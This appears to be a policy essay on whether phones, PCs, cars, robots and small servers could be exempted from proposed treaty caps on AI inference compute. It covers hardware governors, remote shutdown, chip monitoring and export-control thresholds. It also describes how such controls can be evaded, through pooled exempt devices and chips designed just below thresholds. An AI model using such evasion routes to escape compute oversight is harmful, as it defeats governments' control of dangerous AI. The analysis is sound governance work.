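# Exempting phones, vehicles, robots, personal computers and small servers from limits on AI inference

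## What a limit on AI inference would count, and why small devices are hard to include

A limit on AI inference is a legal cap on the computing power that people may use to run AI models. Inference means using a finished model, for instance to answer a question or steer a car, whereas training means making the model. Proposals for international control of AI have mostly aimed at training, because the largest training runs need huge data centers that are hard to hide. Inference is more spread out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects frontier training to need data centers of five gigawatts by 2028, and inference to need a broad network of data centers around the United States. Inference matters for control because a finished model can do harm simply by running, and with more computing power its owner can run more copies or run them faster. All such limits are still proposals.

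Ordinary devices perform inference too. Phones transcribe speech, cars recognize pedestrians, and a good personal computer can run a conversational open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. A limit that covered all of these would be unenforceable and widely hated, so its drafters need an exemption. They could write a de minimis threshold, which excludes amounts too small to matter, or a device-class exemption, which excludes devices by type or place of use, regardless of performance. A device excluded under either test is an exempt device. Any exemption is vulnerable to pooling, in which one actor uses many exempt devices together, whether or not they are in one place, and so can assemble the capacity that the limit is meant to restrict.

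### How inference uses a chip

A modern AI model consists mostly of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues for closing off the most powerful kinds of AI, Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes training as repeatedly tweaking these numbers to improve the model's score on some task. Inference uses the weights, without changing them, to turn an input into an output.

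A language model reads and writes text as tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. In the first stage, prompt processing, the chip works through all of the user's text in parallel, so it can use each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it, and the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token. Generation speed therefore often depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip reads its memory, than on how fast the chip calculates.

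When a chip generates text for a single user, reading the model's weights from memory takes far longer than the arithmetic. The Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, holds 80 gigabytes in memory and reads that memory at about 3.35 terabytes per second. A model with 30 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 60 gigabytes. Each token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 60 billion operations, which the chip could finish in 0.06 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes 18 milliseconds. A single user therefore gets at most about 55 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. By contrast, processing a prompt of 1,000 tokens keeps them busy for about 60 milliseconds.

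Companies that sell AI services close the gap by batching, or serving many requests at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every request. With about 300 requests in a batch, the calculation takes as long as the reading, and the same chip could in principle produce more than 16,000 tokens per second. Real systems produce fewer because the chip must also store and read a record of each conversation. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token. These active parameters determine how much the chip has to calculate, but the whole model still has to fit in accelerator memory, the memory the chip can use directly for AI work.

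A limit is hard to write because a data center may get 300 times as much text out of a chip as a hobbyist with the same chip. A rule that counts the operations a chip could perform treats the two alike. Counting the operations it actually performs would track their output more closely, but someone would have to meter the chip.

### Units of computing capacity

Capacity usually appears in operations per second (FLOP/s, for floating-point operations) or in H100-equivalents. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. They give the same quantity as a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP is the measure in US export rules, and its formula is

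TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the numbers multiplied,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the factor of 2 is there because each step contains two operations. For the H100 this comes to 989 × 16 = 15,824. The bit length is in the formula because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length brings the two ratings back to nearly the same figure.

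The number 15,824 is also easy to misread. Sixteen H100s together perform 15,824 trillion operations per second, and both figures appear in the MIRI draft. Anyone who copies the number without its unit will be wrong by a factor of sixteen.

Neither unit measures memory. Romeo Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, argues that processing performance is most directly relevant to training but is also a strong proxy for inference. That is reasonable for a data center running full batches, but weaker for a device that serves one person, where memory bandwidth limits speed. Scher and colleagues judge that memory matters less than operations per second for training, but that judgment does not carry over to token-by-token generation.

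### What a limit could cap

An inference limit could apply to the rate at which one AI system runs, the capacity one actor holds, or the total capacity in a country. Its effect on small devices depends on which of these it covers.

Aguirre proposes limiting the rate at which a single system can compute. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay, proposes a hard cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on inference, along with a cap of 10^27 operations on the total computation behind a model's output, including training. At 989 trillion operations per second per chip, 10^20 FLOP/s is about 100,000 H100-equivalents. This matches Aguirre's own conversion of 10^18 FLOP/s to about 1,000 H100s. But Aguirre also equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which is correct only if the B200s are calculating with 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, the figure would be closer to 450. A cap in FLOP/s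 needs to specify the number format, or its effective level will shift by a factor of four or more as chips change.

*Keep the Future Human* defines the capped quantity, the inference compute rate, in its appendixes as the computation that goes into the next output divided by the time between outputs. For a single model running steadily, this is approximately the speed of the whole cluster that runs it. Under the definition, a computation counts toward an output only if changing its result could change that output. Two customers in the same batch do not normally affect each other's answers, so a strict count would separate them, while the approximation attributes the entire cluster's computation to one system. For a popular chatbot, the two methods could give results that differ by a factor of thousands. Aguirre would leave the detailed counting standard to a body such as NIST, the US standards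 institute, which would have to choose between them.

The appendix on implementation first limits only training. The US government would ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed the training cap, and would open talks with other countries. Within about a year, makers of AI hardware would have to build in controls. Any cluster with high-speed connections and a capacity of 10^18 FLOP/s, one percent of the inference cap, would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive telemetry from the chips and requests to do more computation. By default the governor would be the company that sold the chips. It could license computation in small increments, impose a speed limit, or restrict which chips may connect to which. The chips' custodians would report their total computation to a US agency.

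The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The hardware would eventually report directly to this agency. The agency would agree on limits with the member states, and could lower them as algorithms improve or raise them if that proved safe. Running anything above 10^20 FLOP/s would be illegal until the countries agreed to lift the cap. A separate provision would protect developers from strict liability if they stayed below a threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps. Developers would need only credible estimates of their computation to claim this protection.

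No phone or personal computer comes near 10^18 FLOP/s, so this scheme leaves out small devices without needing a special exemption. Aguirre expects most consumers to notice little. The scheme has two weaknesses. Its trigger depends on high-speed connections, so any number of machines spread across the ordinary internet would escape it. Aguirre also concedes that as hardware gets faster, the rules will cover smaller and smaller clusters, perhaps even individual chips.

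A limit on the total computing power one actor holds would work differently from Aguirre's cap, which applies to each system separately. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the capacity of OpenAI's data centers at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, seventeen times Aguirre's cap. OpenAI could have all of that and still comply with Aguirre's rule, provided that no single system used more than a seventeenth of it. A limit on holdings would prevent this, but it would need to define holding. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, assigns rented chips to the cloud company when it counts owners and to the AI developer when it counts users. Its user count, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, combines research, training and inference in one total. Small devices are harder to assign. If a company's app runs a model on ten million customers' phones, the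 customers own the phones, but the phones may still be serving the company's purposes.

A treaty that limits each country's total would have to assign chips rented across borders to one country or the other. The figures for China in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, for example, leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The treaty would also have to specify whether exempt devices count toward the total. Counting them would require estimating capacity that nobody inspects, but leaving them out would let a government that has reached its limit continue on consumer hardware.

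### How far the existing proposals reach inference

The MIRI draft mainly limits training. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence, by which Scher and colleagues mean AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. People could keep running existing models, with no cap on how much.

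Its rules on chips would nevertheless affect inference. Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared, monitored facility, even if it was never used for training. The monitors could restrict its connections, operations per second or memory bandwidth, and could order it shut off if they were unable to verify its use. Scher and colleagues chose this design because it did not seem obvious to them, as of August 2025, that running existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They say that controls would have to cover inference as well once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference or automate a substantial part of AI development, and that these controls would be "more invasive".

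The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *Plan A* in July 2026 as both a scenario and a policy recommendation. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, move AI chips into data centers that both can audit, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander (2026) lists the plan's rules on chips in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and the data centers that host the chips would all register with the government and accept inspections, and either country would eventually be able to halt the chips remotely. These rules apply whatever the chips are used for, including inference. Only data centers that train models would have to publish basic facts about their operations and prove what code they are running. The ban on new open-weight models from 2030 would also apply only to those data centers, but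 it would indirectly limit which models exempt devices could run. Nobody would search for the open-weight models already in circulation.

Plan A also seems to contain numerical limits on inference. According to a critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would allow 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that keep no record of what users type, 100 million for services with a weaker guarantee of privacy, and 100 billion for services with no guarantee. These limits apply to the total for each type of service, while Aguirre's cap applies to a single system. The reviewer objects that governments would have physical access to nearly all AI activity, and compares this to access to every file on a person's computer. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger share of unrecorded inference and without the ban on open-weight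 models. If the reviewer is right about the monitoring, exempt devices would become one of the few places where people could use AI in private, which would make the exemption more valuable to honest and dishonest users alike.

### Why small devices need an exemption

Verification works best where chips are concentrated. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), states that made a serious effort could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years by installing special-purpose hardware in data centers and building one mutually trusted center for private computations. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, report that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centers that countries could declare. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Inspectors could therefore reach most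 of the capacity without entering homes.

Smaller computing sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding sites with fewer than 100 may become quite difficult. Phones and laptops would be hard to inspect because there are billions of them. Checking a billion devices would take 200,000 inspectors a full year if each checked twenty devices a day for 250 days. Each result would hold only until the device's owner installed different software.

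Remote control would be an imperfect substitute for visits. Most modern phones, as Aguirre points out, already contain hardware that accepts only approved operating-system software, and manufacturers can lock a stolen phone remotely. But a treaty would restrict owners with features that now protect them. Only some laptops have these features, and requiring them in new products would not change the machines already sold. Scher and colleagues consider remote monitoring immature even for AI chips in data centers, and they note that owners could decline to update the firmware.

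Although Scher and colleagues want inspectors to live alongside data centers, for decades if necessary, they doubt that monitoring consumer computers is feasible and call it "certainly not morally desirable" in any case. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 offers a precedent for exempting what inspectors cannot see. It left out underground nuclear tests because they were too difficult to detect. The drawback was that governments could legally continue their testing programs underground.

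A drafter can err by covering harmless devices or by leaving out capacity that matters. Covering harmless devices burdens people who pose no danger, reduces public support for the agreement and takes up inspectors' time with gaming computers. Scher and colleagues considered both errors when they set their cluster threshold. They wanted it high enough that ordinary people would not cross it by accident, but low enough to make it difficult to split a prohibited training run among many small sets of chips. Lowering a threshold leaves out less capacity but covers more harmless devices. It cannot bring all the capacity that matters under the limit, because one actor can gather many exempt devices. At just under 16 H100-equivalents each, about 6,250 installations would reach Aguirre's cap. At the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, they would cost about $3 billion, which a government could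 afford but a hobbyist could not.

If an AI model fits on a single device, a thousand such devices can answer a thousand separate requests without communicating. The usual case for discounting scattered hardware is based on training, in which chips must constantly exchange results. Alexander argues that slow connections and small memories make many small chips far less useful than their combined ratings suggest, and reports that the largest decentralized training run reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. This argument is sound for training, but it applies to inference only when a model is too large for one device and several have to share it. How much inference an exemption would leave outside the limit therefore depends first on which models a single phone, car or small server can run.

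## What phones, vehicles, robots, personal computers and small servers can run

The devices an exemption might cover range from phones costing about $1,000 to servers costing about $250,000, and their memory bandwidth varies just as widely. A good phone can run a model with a few billion weights, while a server with eight data-center chips can hold one with a trillion.

### Specifications of current devices

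Makers rate their AI hardware in ways that are hard to compare. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, the product page for the company's fastest gaming card, lists 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second) without naming a number format. NVIDIA's full specifications for the card show that the figure applies to 4-bit numbers, and only with sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip half of its multiplications when two of every four weights are zero. Without sparsity, the card reaches 1,676 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 419 trillion at 16 bits. The 16-bit figure falls to 209.5 trillion if the card adds up the results at 32-bit precision, as is common in AI work. This is the figure to compare with the H100's 989 trillion, and it is one-sixteenth of the advertised number.

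NVIDIA also rates its computers for cars, robots and desks at 4 bits with sparsity. Their entries in the table below are estimates, calculated by dividing the advertised figure by eight (two for sparsity times four for the longer numbers).

Phones are less well documented. Apple (2026) promises that the iPhone 18 Pro will have 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the previous model and double the AI processing power, but gives no absolute figure for either. According to leaks reported by Notebookcheck, a hardware review site, the phone reads its memory over a 96-bit connection, up from 64 bits. At 9.6 billion transfers per second, a common memory speed in recent flagship phones, that connection would carry about 115 gigabytes per second (96 × 9.6 ÷ 8). Triggs (2026), in *Apple's A20 Pro chip puts the iPhone 18 Pro well ahead*, mentions reports of a newer type of memory, so the true figure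 could differ. Triggs also warns that doubling the available computation need not double performance, and notes that Google does not disclose which number formats its own phone chip supports. A rule written in operations per second would therefore require some makers to publish figures they do not now disclose.

| Device | Operations per second, 16-bit, no sparsity | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Price |
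|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone: iPhone 18 Pro | unpublished | unpublished | about 115 GB/s (estimate) | a few watts | $1,199 |
| Laptop: MacBook Pro with M5 chip (2025) | unpublished | up to 32 GB | 153 GB/s | 70 W charger | $1,599 at launch |
| Gaming card: GeForce RTX 5090 | 209.5 trillion | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W | $5,000 or more |
| Large-memory desktop: DGX Spark | about 125 trillion | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 240 W power supply | $3,999 at launch |
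| Car computer: DRIVE AGX Thor | about 250 trillion | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | depends on the car | by contract |
| Robot module: Jetson T5000 | about 260 trillion | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | $3,499 as a developer kit |
| Server: eight H100s | 7,912 trillion | 640 GB | 26,800 GB/s | up to 10.2 kW | about $250,000 |

The robot module has the same memory and bandwidth as the large-memory desktop and roughly twice its processing speed. Someone who wants to run a language model can buy either one, regardless of the maker's intended use.

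Personal computers vary more than any other class, from a small fraction of a data-center chip's performance to more than twice as much as one chip. Blanchard (2025), in *New Categories of High-Performance AI PCs Are Here*, estimates that the DGX Spark has about twenty times the AI processing speed of Microsoft's Copilot+ laptops. Dell sells a laptop with a separate AI card that has 64 GB of its own memory and performs 450 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The DGX Station, which stands beside a desk, is the most powerful. It has 784 GB of memory and a rating of 20,000 trillion operations per second, which comes to about 2,500 trillion at 16 bits, or about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

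Small servers also fall on both sides of the registration threshold that Scher and colleagues propose, which is 16 H100-equivalents. A server with eight H100s is well below it, but the same kind of server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips has about 18 H100-equivalents.

When Epoch AI studied gaming cards in August 2025, an RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500. It now costs at least twice that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. A later Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*, found resellers asking as much as $9,500. Prices for graphics cards in general rose 35 percent in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). High prices slow the spread of capable hardware, but people can still use the cards they already own.

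### How a gaming card compares with an H100

The RTX 5090 has 21 percent of the H100's 16-bit operations per second, 40 percent of its memory and 53 percent of its memory bandwidth. When it runs a model with 31 billion weights, compressed to about 20 GB, for one user, memory bandwidth mostly limits speed, so the card is about half as fast as an H100. When it runs the same model for a large batch of users, arithmetic limits speed, and the card is about a fifth as fast. It is almost useless for a model that needs 60 GB, which does not fit in its memory.

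The card's TPP depends on the precision at which it adds up its results. With 16-bit sums, it performs 419 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 419 × 16, or 6,704, which is 42 percent of the H100's 15,824. With 32-bit sums, the card's TPP is half as large, while the H100 runs at the same speed. If a rule doesn't specify the precision of the sums, the card's TPP is open to dispute by a factor of two.

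Manufacturers decide how much memory to give a card partly for commercial reasons. NVIDIA uses the same chip in the RTX 5090, a gaming card, and the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with slightly more of the chip's processing units switched on. According to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, the workstation card has 96 GB of memory, three times as much as the gaming card. A limit on operations per second would treat the two cards almost the same, although the workstation card can hold a model three times as large.

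The H100 is a fixed point of comparison, but data-center chips keep improving. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that these chips' 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 years or more to double. NVIDIA's gaming cards have improved more slowly. From the RTX 3090 of 2020 to the RTX 5090 of 2025, 16-bit speed grew by a factor of 2.9, while the data-center trend implies roughly a factor of eight over the same period. The gaming cards' bandwidth grew by a factor of 1.9 and their memory by only a third. Gaming cards have therefore fallen further behind in serving large batches than in serving single users.

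### How fast one device can generate text

Since a device that serves one user reads all the active parameters for each token, its speed has a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters

The number of bytes per weight depends on compression. A weight takes two bytes at 16 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. People who run models at home mostly use 4-bit versions, which are smaller but lose some accuracy. Their files average somewhat more than half a byte per weight because they keep some weights at higher precision.

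Google's Gemma 4 E2B is an open-weight model small enough for a phone. Intelligibberish (2026), a blog that compares open-weight models, reports that it fits in about 1.5 GB. On a phone with a memory bandwidth of 115 GB per second, the maximum speed would be 115 ÷ 1.5, or about 77 tokens per second. The blog reports more than 60 tokens per second on "edge hardware" (small devices such as phones) but does not name the device. The two numbers are compatible, but the measurement is too loose to show much more than that.

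The larger Gemma 4 31B is a better test for a gaming card. It uses all of its 31 billion weights for every token and needs about 20 GB at 4 bits. The RTX 5090 can read 1,792 GB from memory per second, so it could produce at most about 90 tokens per second. Intelligibberish reports more than 30 tokens per second on a card with 24 GB. NVIDIA's top two 24 GB cards, the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090, have ceilings of 47 and 50, so the measured speed is around three fifths of the maximum. At the same efficiency, the RTX 5090 would produce about 54 tokens per second, or 4.7 million a day, which is much faster than people read.

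Models that use only a small share of their weights for each token have a higher theoretical speed. Gemma 4 also comes in a version with 26 billion weights that uses only about 4 billion of them per token. At 4 bits that means reading 2 GB per token, so a 16 GB card such as the RTX 5080, with 960 GB per second of memory bandwidth, could in theory reach 480 tokens per second. Intelligibberish reports a little over 40. One likely reason is that the whole model takes up 18 GB, so part of it has to sit in the computer's main memory, which is far slower. The formula gives an upper bound, which can be far above the actual speed when a model is slightly too big for the card.

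Large-memory desktops can hold large models but run some of them slowly. Blanchard writes that the DGX Spark can handle models of up to 200 billion parameters. At 4 bits, such a model takes up 100 GB and fits in memory. But if it uses all of its weights for each token, the machine's memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s limits it to fewer than three tokens per second. A model of the same size with 5 billion active parameters could reach at most about 110. Blanchard's list of models the machine can run needs correcting, because it includes Claude 3 and GPT-3, whose makers never released the weights, and DeepSeek R1, whose full version has 671 billion parameters and would need about 336 GB even at 4 bits.

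A device can sometimes run a model that does not fit in its memory. StorageReview notes that a card can load weights directly from a storage drive while it works. But the fastest consumer drives read about 14 GB per second, and the full DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, or 18.5 GB at 4 bits. If every weight had to come from the drive, the model would produce less than one token per second, or about 65,000 a day. That is too slow for conversation but might be enough for someone who can leave a question running overnight.

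The ceiling also applies only to a single user, and a gaming card can batch requests just as a data center does. Each token from Gemma 4 31B takes about 62 billion operations, so the arithmetic units of an RTX 5090 could in principle supply 3,400 tokens per second, nearly forty times the single-user ceiling. The real figure would be well below that, because the card would have only about 12 GB left for its records of the conversations. But an owner who runs a dozen AI agents at once will still get many more tokens per second from the card than one who chats with it. Estimates of exempt capacity based on single-user speeds will therefore be too low.

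### How far consumer hardware trails the frontier

The most direct measurement is more than a year old. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, in July 2025 EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights from LG AI Research in South Korea, scored 74 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent in December 2024.

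Epoch AI cautions that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. One example in its data is Hunyuan-4B, which the Chinese company Tencent released in August 2025. The model has about 4 billion weights and would fit on a phone. It scored 61 percent on GPQA-Diamond, which put it about eleven months behind the frontier. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 52 percent. That was slightly above Anthropic's Claude 2.1 of November 2023 but far below Claude 3 Opus of February 2024, so by that test it was at least a year and a half behind.

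Compression further lowers a model's performance on these devices relative to its published benchmark scores, which usually come from the uncompressed version. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights needs 64 GB of memory, twice what an RTX 5090 has, so the card can run only a compressed copy.

Epoch AI has not repeated the study for consumer hardware, but it still tracks open-weight models of all sizes, and most of the best ones need a server. Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in some fields. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, gives 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about 7 months for a test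 of spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

Lags are also longer on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The difference supports Epoch AI's caution about small models, which have the most to gain from tuning.

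In 2025, the models that fit on one gaming card were about 3 to 9 months behind the best open-weight models of any size. If that gap has not changed, such models trail the frontier in late 2026 by about 7 to 13 months in general and perhaps 9 to 16 months in cybersecurity. This estimate is rough because it combines studies that used different tests, so a drafter who wants a firm number would need to commission a new measurement.

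If the frontier accelerates, the gap in ability between consumer and frontier models will also widen, even if the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year on its index after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gap would take seven months to close. A lag of four months implies that the frontier has recently risen faster, at around 24 points a year.

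### What the 2026 models can do on one device

Gemma 4 31B can run on a single gaming card. Intelligibberish reports that in May 2026 it ranked third among open-weight models on Arena AI, where people choose between pairs of anonymous answers, ahead of many models several times its size. It scored 89.2 percent on the 2026 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students. The owner of one card can therefore have a capable tutor, programmer or translator that works without an internet connection, keeps no record outside the house and can run all day. But both tests measure short tasks. Long projects are harder on a single card because the record of a long conversation has to fit in the same 32 GB of memory as the model.

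Models that run on phones are further behind. Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, found that Gemma 4 E4B, a free model that runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o on a coding benchmark 23 months after GPT-4o came out. That is only one benchmark, and it is easy by 2026 standards, but the result is consistent with Hunyuan-4B's lag on MMLU-Pro.

The next generation of phones may shorten this lag. Android Authority reports that Qualcomm, which makes chips for many Android phones, says its new processor will run models with up to 30 billion parameters that use only some of them for each token. A model of that size takes up at least 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Few phones have that much memory to spare, although Qualcomm's 2025 chip already supported up to 24 GB, according to Jon Peddie Research. If the model used 3 billion parameters for each token, it could generate about 50 tokens per second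 at 2025 memory speeds. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B, a July 2025 model with these parameter counts, scored 71 percent on GPQA-Diamond, close to o1's score. If Qualcomm's claim is right, an expensive phone will be able to run models that needed a good gaming graphics card a year earlier.

No phone can keep up its top speed for long, though. Triggs notes that phone processors often do well in short tests but overheat and lose much of their performance after several minutes of heavy use. Apple has enlarged the cooling system in the iPhone 18 Pro and claims 40 percent better sustained performance. Continuous inference would still drain the battery, so a phone that works around the clock has to stay plugged in.

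Computers in cars and robots spend most of the day running software that has to recognize objects and choose movements within a fraction of a second, and the maker normally decides which programs they run. The car computer in the table has 64 GB of memory, so it could hold Gemma 4 31B and produce up to 13 tokens per second while the car is parked, if the owner could install the model.

Unlike the other devices, a small server can hold the best open-weight models. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, which leaves room for many conversations at once. The leading open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, whose flagship models have hundreds of billions of weights. Epoch AI's researchers used it to write working attacks on the Firefox browser, based on security fixes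 that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. They succeeded against six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

No exempt device can run the strongest closed models, such as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, as long as the companies keep the weights secret. If someone stole or leaked the weights, whether a device could run the models would depend on its memory. A gaming card would probably have too little, but a server with eight chips might have enough.

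## Setting the exemption by a device's performance

An exemption based on performance covers every device that performs below a stated threshold, regardless of who owns it or what it is for. This is practical because a maker can print the performance figure on the box and a customs officer can check a model against a list. But a device can be low on one quality that matters for inference and high on another. A DGX Spark desktop has 13 percent of an H100's processing performance, 8 percent of its memory bandwidth and 160 percent of its memory.

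The table makes the same comparison for other chips. Four of them are made for data centers: NVIDIA's A100, which came out in 2020; the H20, which NVIDIA designed for sale in China; the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory; and the MI325X from NVIDIA's competitor AMD.

| Device | TPP | TPP (H100 = 1) | Memory (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | about 2,000 | 0.13 | 1.60 | 0.08 |
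| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 1.43 |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 1.31 | 3.20 | 1.79 |

US export rules have used several of these measures since 2022, and chipmakers have redesigned products around them. The rules are meant to keep advanced chips out of China and are not aimed specifically at consumer devices. But companies selling exempt devices would have the same incentive as those selling to China to offer as much useful capacity as possible just below the threshold.

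### Operations per second and TPP

Operations per second determine how fast a device processes prompts and how much text it can generate for a large batch of users. TPP largely removes the dependence on number format, but it still depends on the precision of the sums. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of the US controls, gives NVIDIA's previous top gaming card, the RTX 4090, a TPP of 5,284.8, based on its speed with 16-bit sums. With 32-bit sums the figure would be about half that, which would put the card below the main US threshold of 4,800. The technical notes to the US rule resolve this by using the highest TPP among all the formats a chip supports, without sparsity. An exemption would need a similar note.

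It would also need to be based on the total performance of a device rather than the performance of each chip. US regulations require exporters to add up the TPP of every chip in an item, according to a copy from August 2026 posted by CustomsMobile. Without that step, a server with eight chips, each just under 4,800 TPP, would qualify just as a desktop with one such chip would, even though the server would have more than twice the processing performance of an H100.

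Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the first US rule, of October 2022, applied to a chip only if it met several conditions, including a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. A maker could avoid the rule by falling below either threshold. In March 2023, NVIDIA announced the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic performance but had slower connections. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) notes that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model. The slower connections would have mattered even less for inference, because copies of a model on separate chips do not need to communicate.

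In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which administers the controls, replaced these conditions with simpler ones. The new rule covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its connections.

Checking a chip's TPP is harder than calculating it. The theoretical maximum depends on how many arithmetic units the chip has and how fast they run, and a test program can only show that the chip reaches at least a certain speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that even the factories that make the chips struggle to check, because customers may misstate a chip's performance and contracts may forbid the factory to examine the design. Even with the design file, a factory might not be able to determine the TPP. A packaging company can also combine several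 permitted chips into a product that exceeds the threshold.

The agency concluded that controls would work better with features a factory can verify, such as the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, but these would be poor tests for an exemption. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has about 92 billion transistors and the H100, a data-center chip, has about 80 billion, so any transistor limit that covered the H100 would also cover the RTX 5090. An earlier US warning sign avoided this problem by requiring both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that data-center chips use and gaming cards do not. But the agency found that some chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the TPP threshold.

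An exemption for consumer devices has an advantage over an export control because a laboratory can buy the finished devices in a shop and test them without relying on the designer or the factory. The laboratory would still have to decide whether a limit on a chip's speed is permanent. For example, the RTX 5090 runs 32-bit sums at half speed because NVIDIA chose to limit it. NVIDIA's workstation card with the same chip runs them at full speed. If a maker can remove a restriction with new software, the laboratory should test the device as though the restriction were absent.

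### Performance per chip area

A TPP threshold for single chips invites makers to sell several smaller ones. The US answer was performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the strictest controls apply to a chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second set of controls covers chips with

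- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The H20 avoided all of these. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 line. NVIDIA based it on the same 814-square-millimeter piece of silicon as the H100 but disabled most of the arithmetic performance, so its density is 2.9. A chip with the same performance and an area of 740 square millimeters or less would have had a density of at least 3.2, and the rule would have applied. A maker can thus lower a chip's density by leaving silicon unused. This raises the cost of each chip, but NVIDIA evidently thought it worthwhile.

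Density is a poor basis for deciding which devices to exempt from a limit on inference, although it is partly easy to check, because anyone who opens the package can measure the silicon. A phone chip of 100 square millimeters that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 320 and a density of 3.2, which is higher than the H20's. The US rule excludes such phones only because it doesn't cover chips with a TPP below 1,600. Density also doesn't account for memory, and someone who pools devices has little reason to care about the size of their chips. An exemption based on the total performance of each device or installation would deal with small chips more directly.

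### Memory bandwidth and the H20

NVIDIA's H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. IFP reports that the H20 is about 20 percent faster at inference, as one would expect from the ratio of their bandwidths when a chip serves few users.

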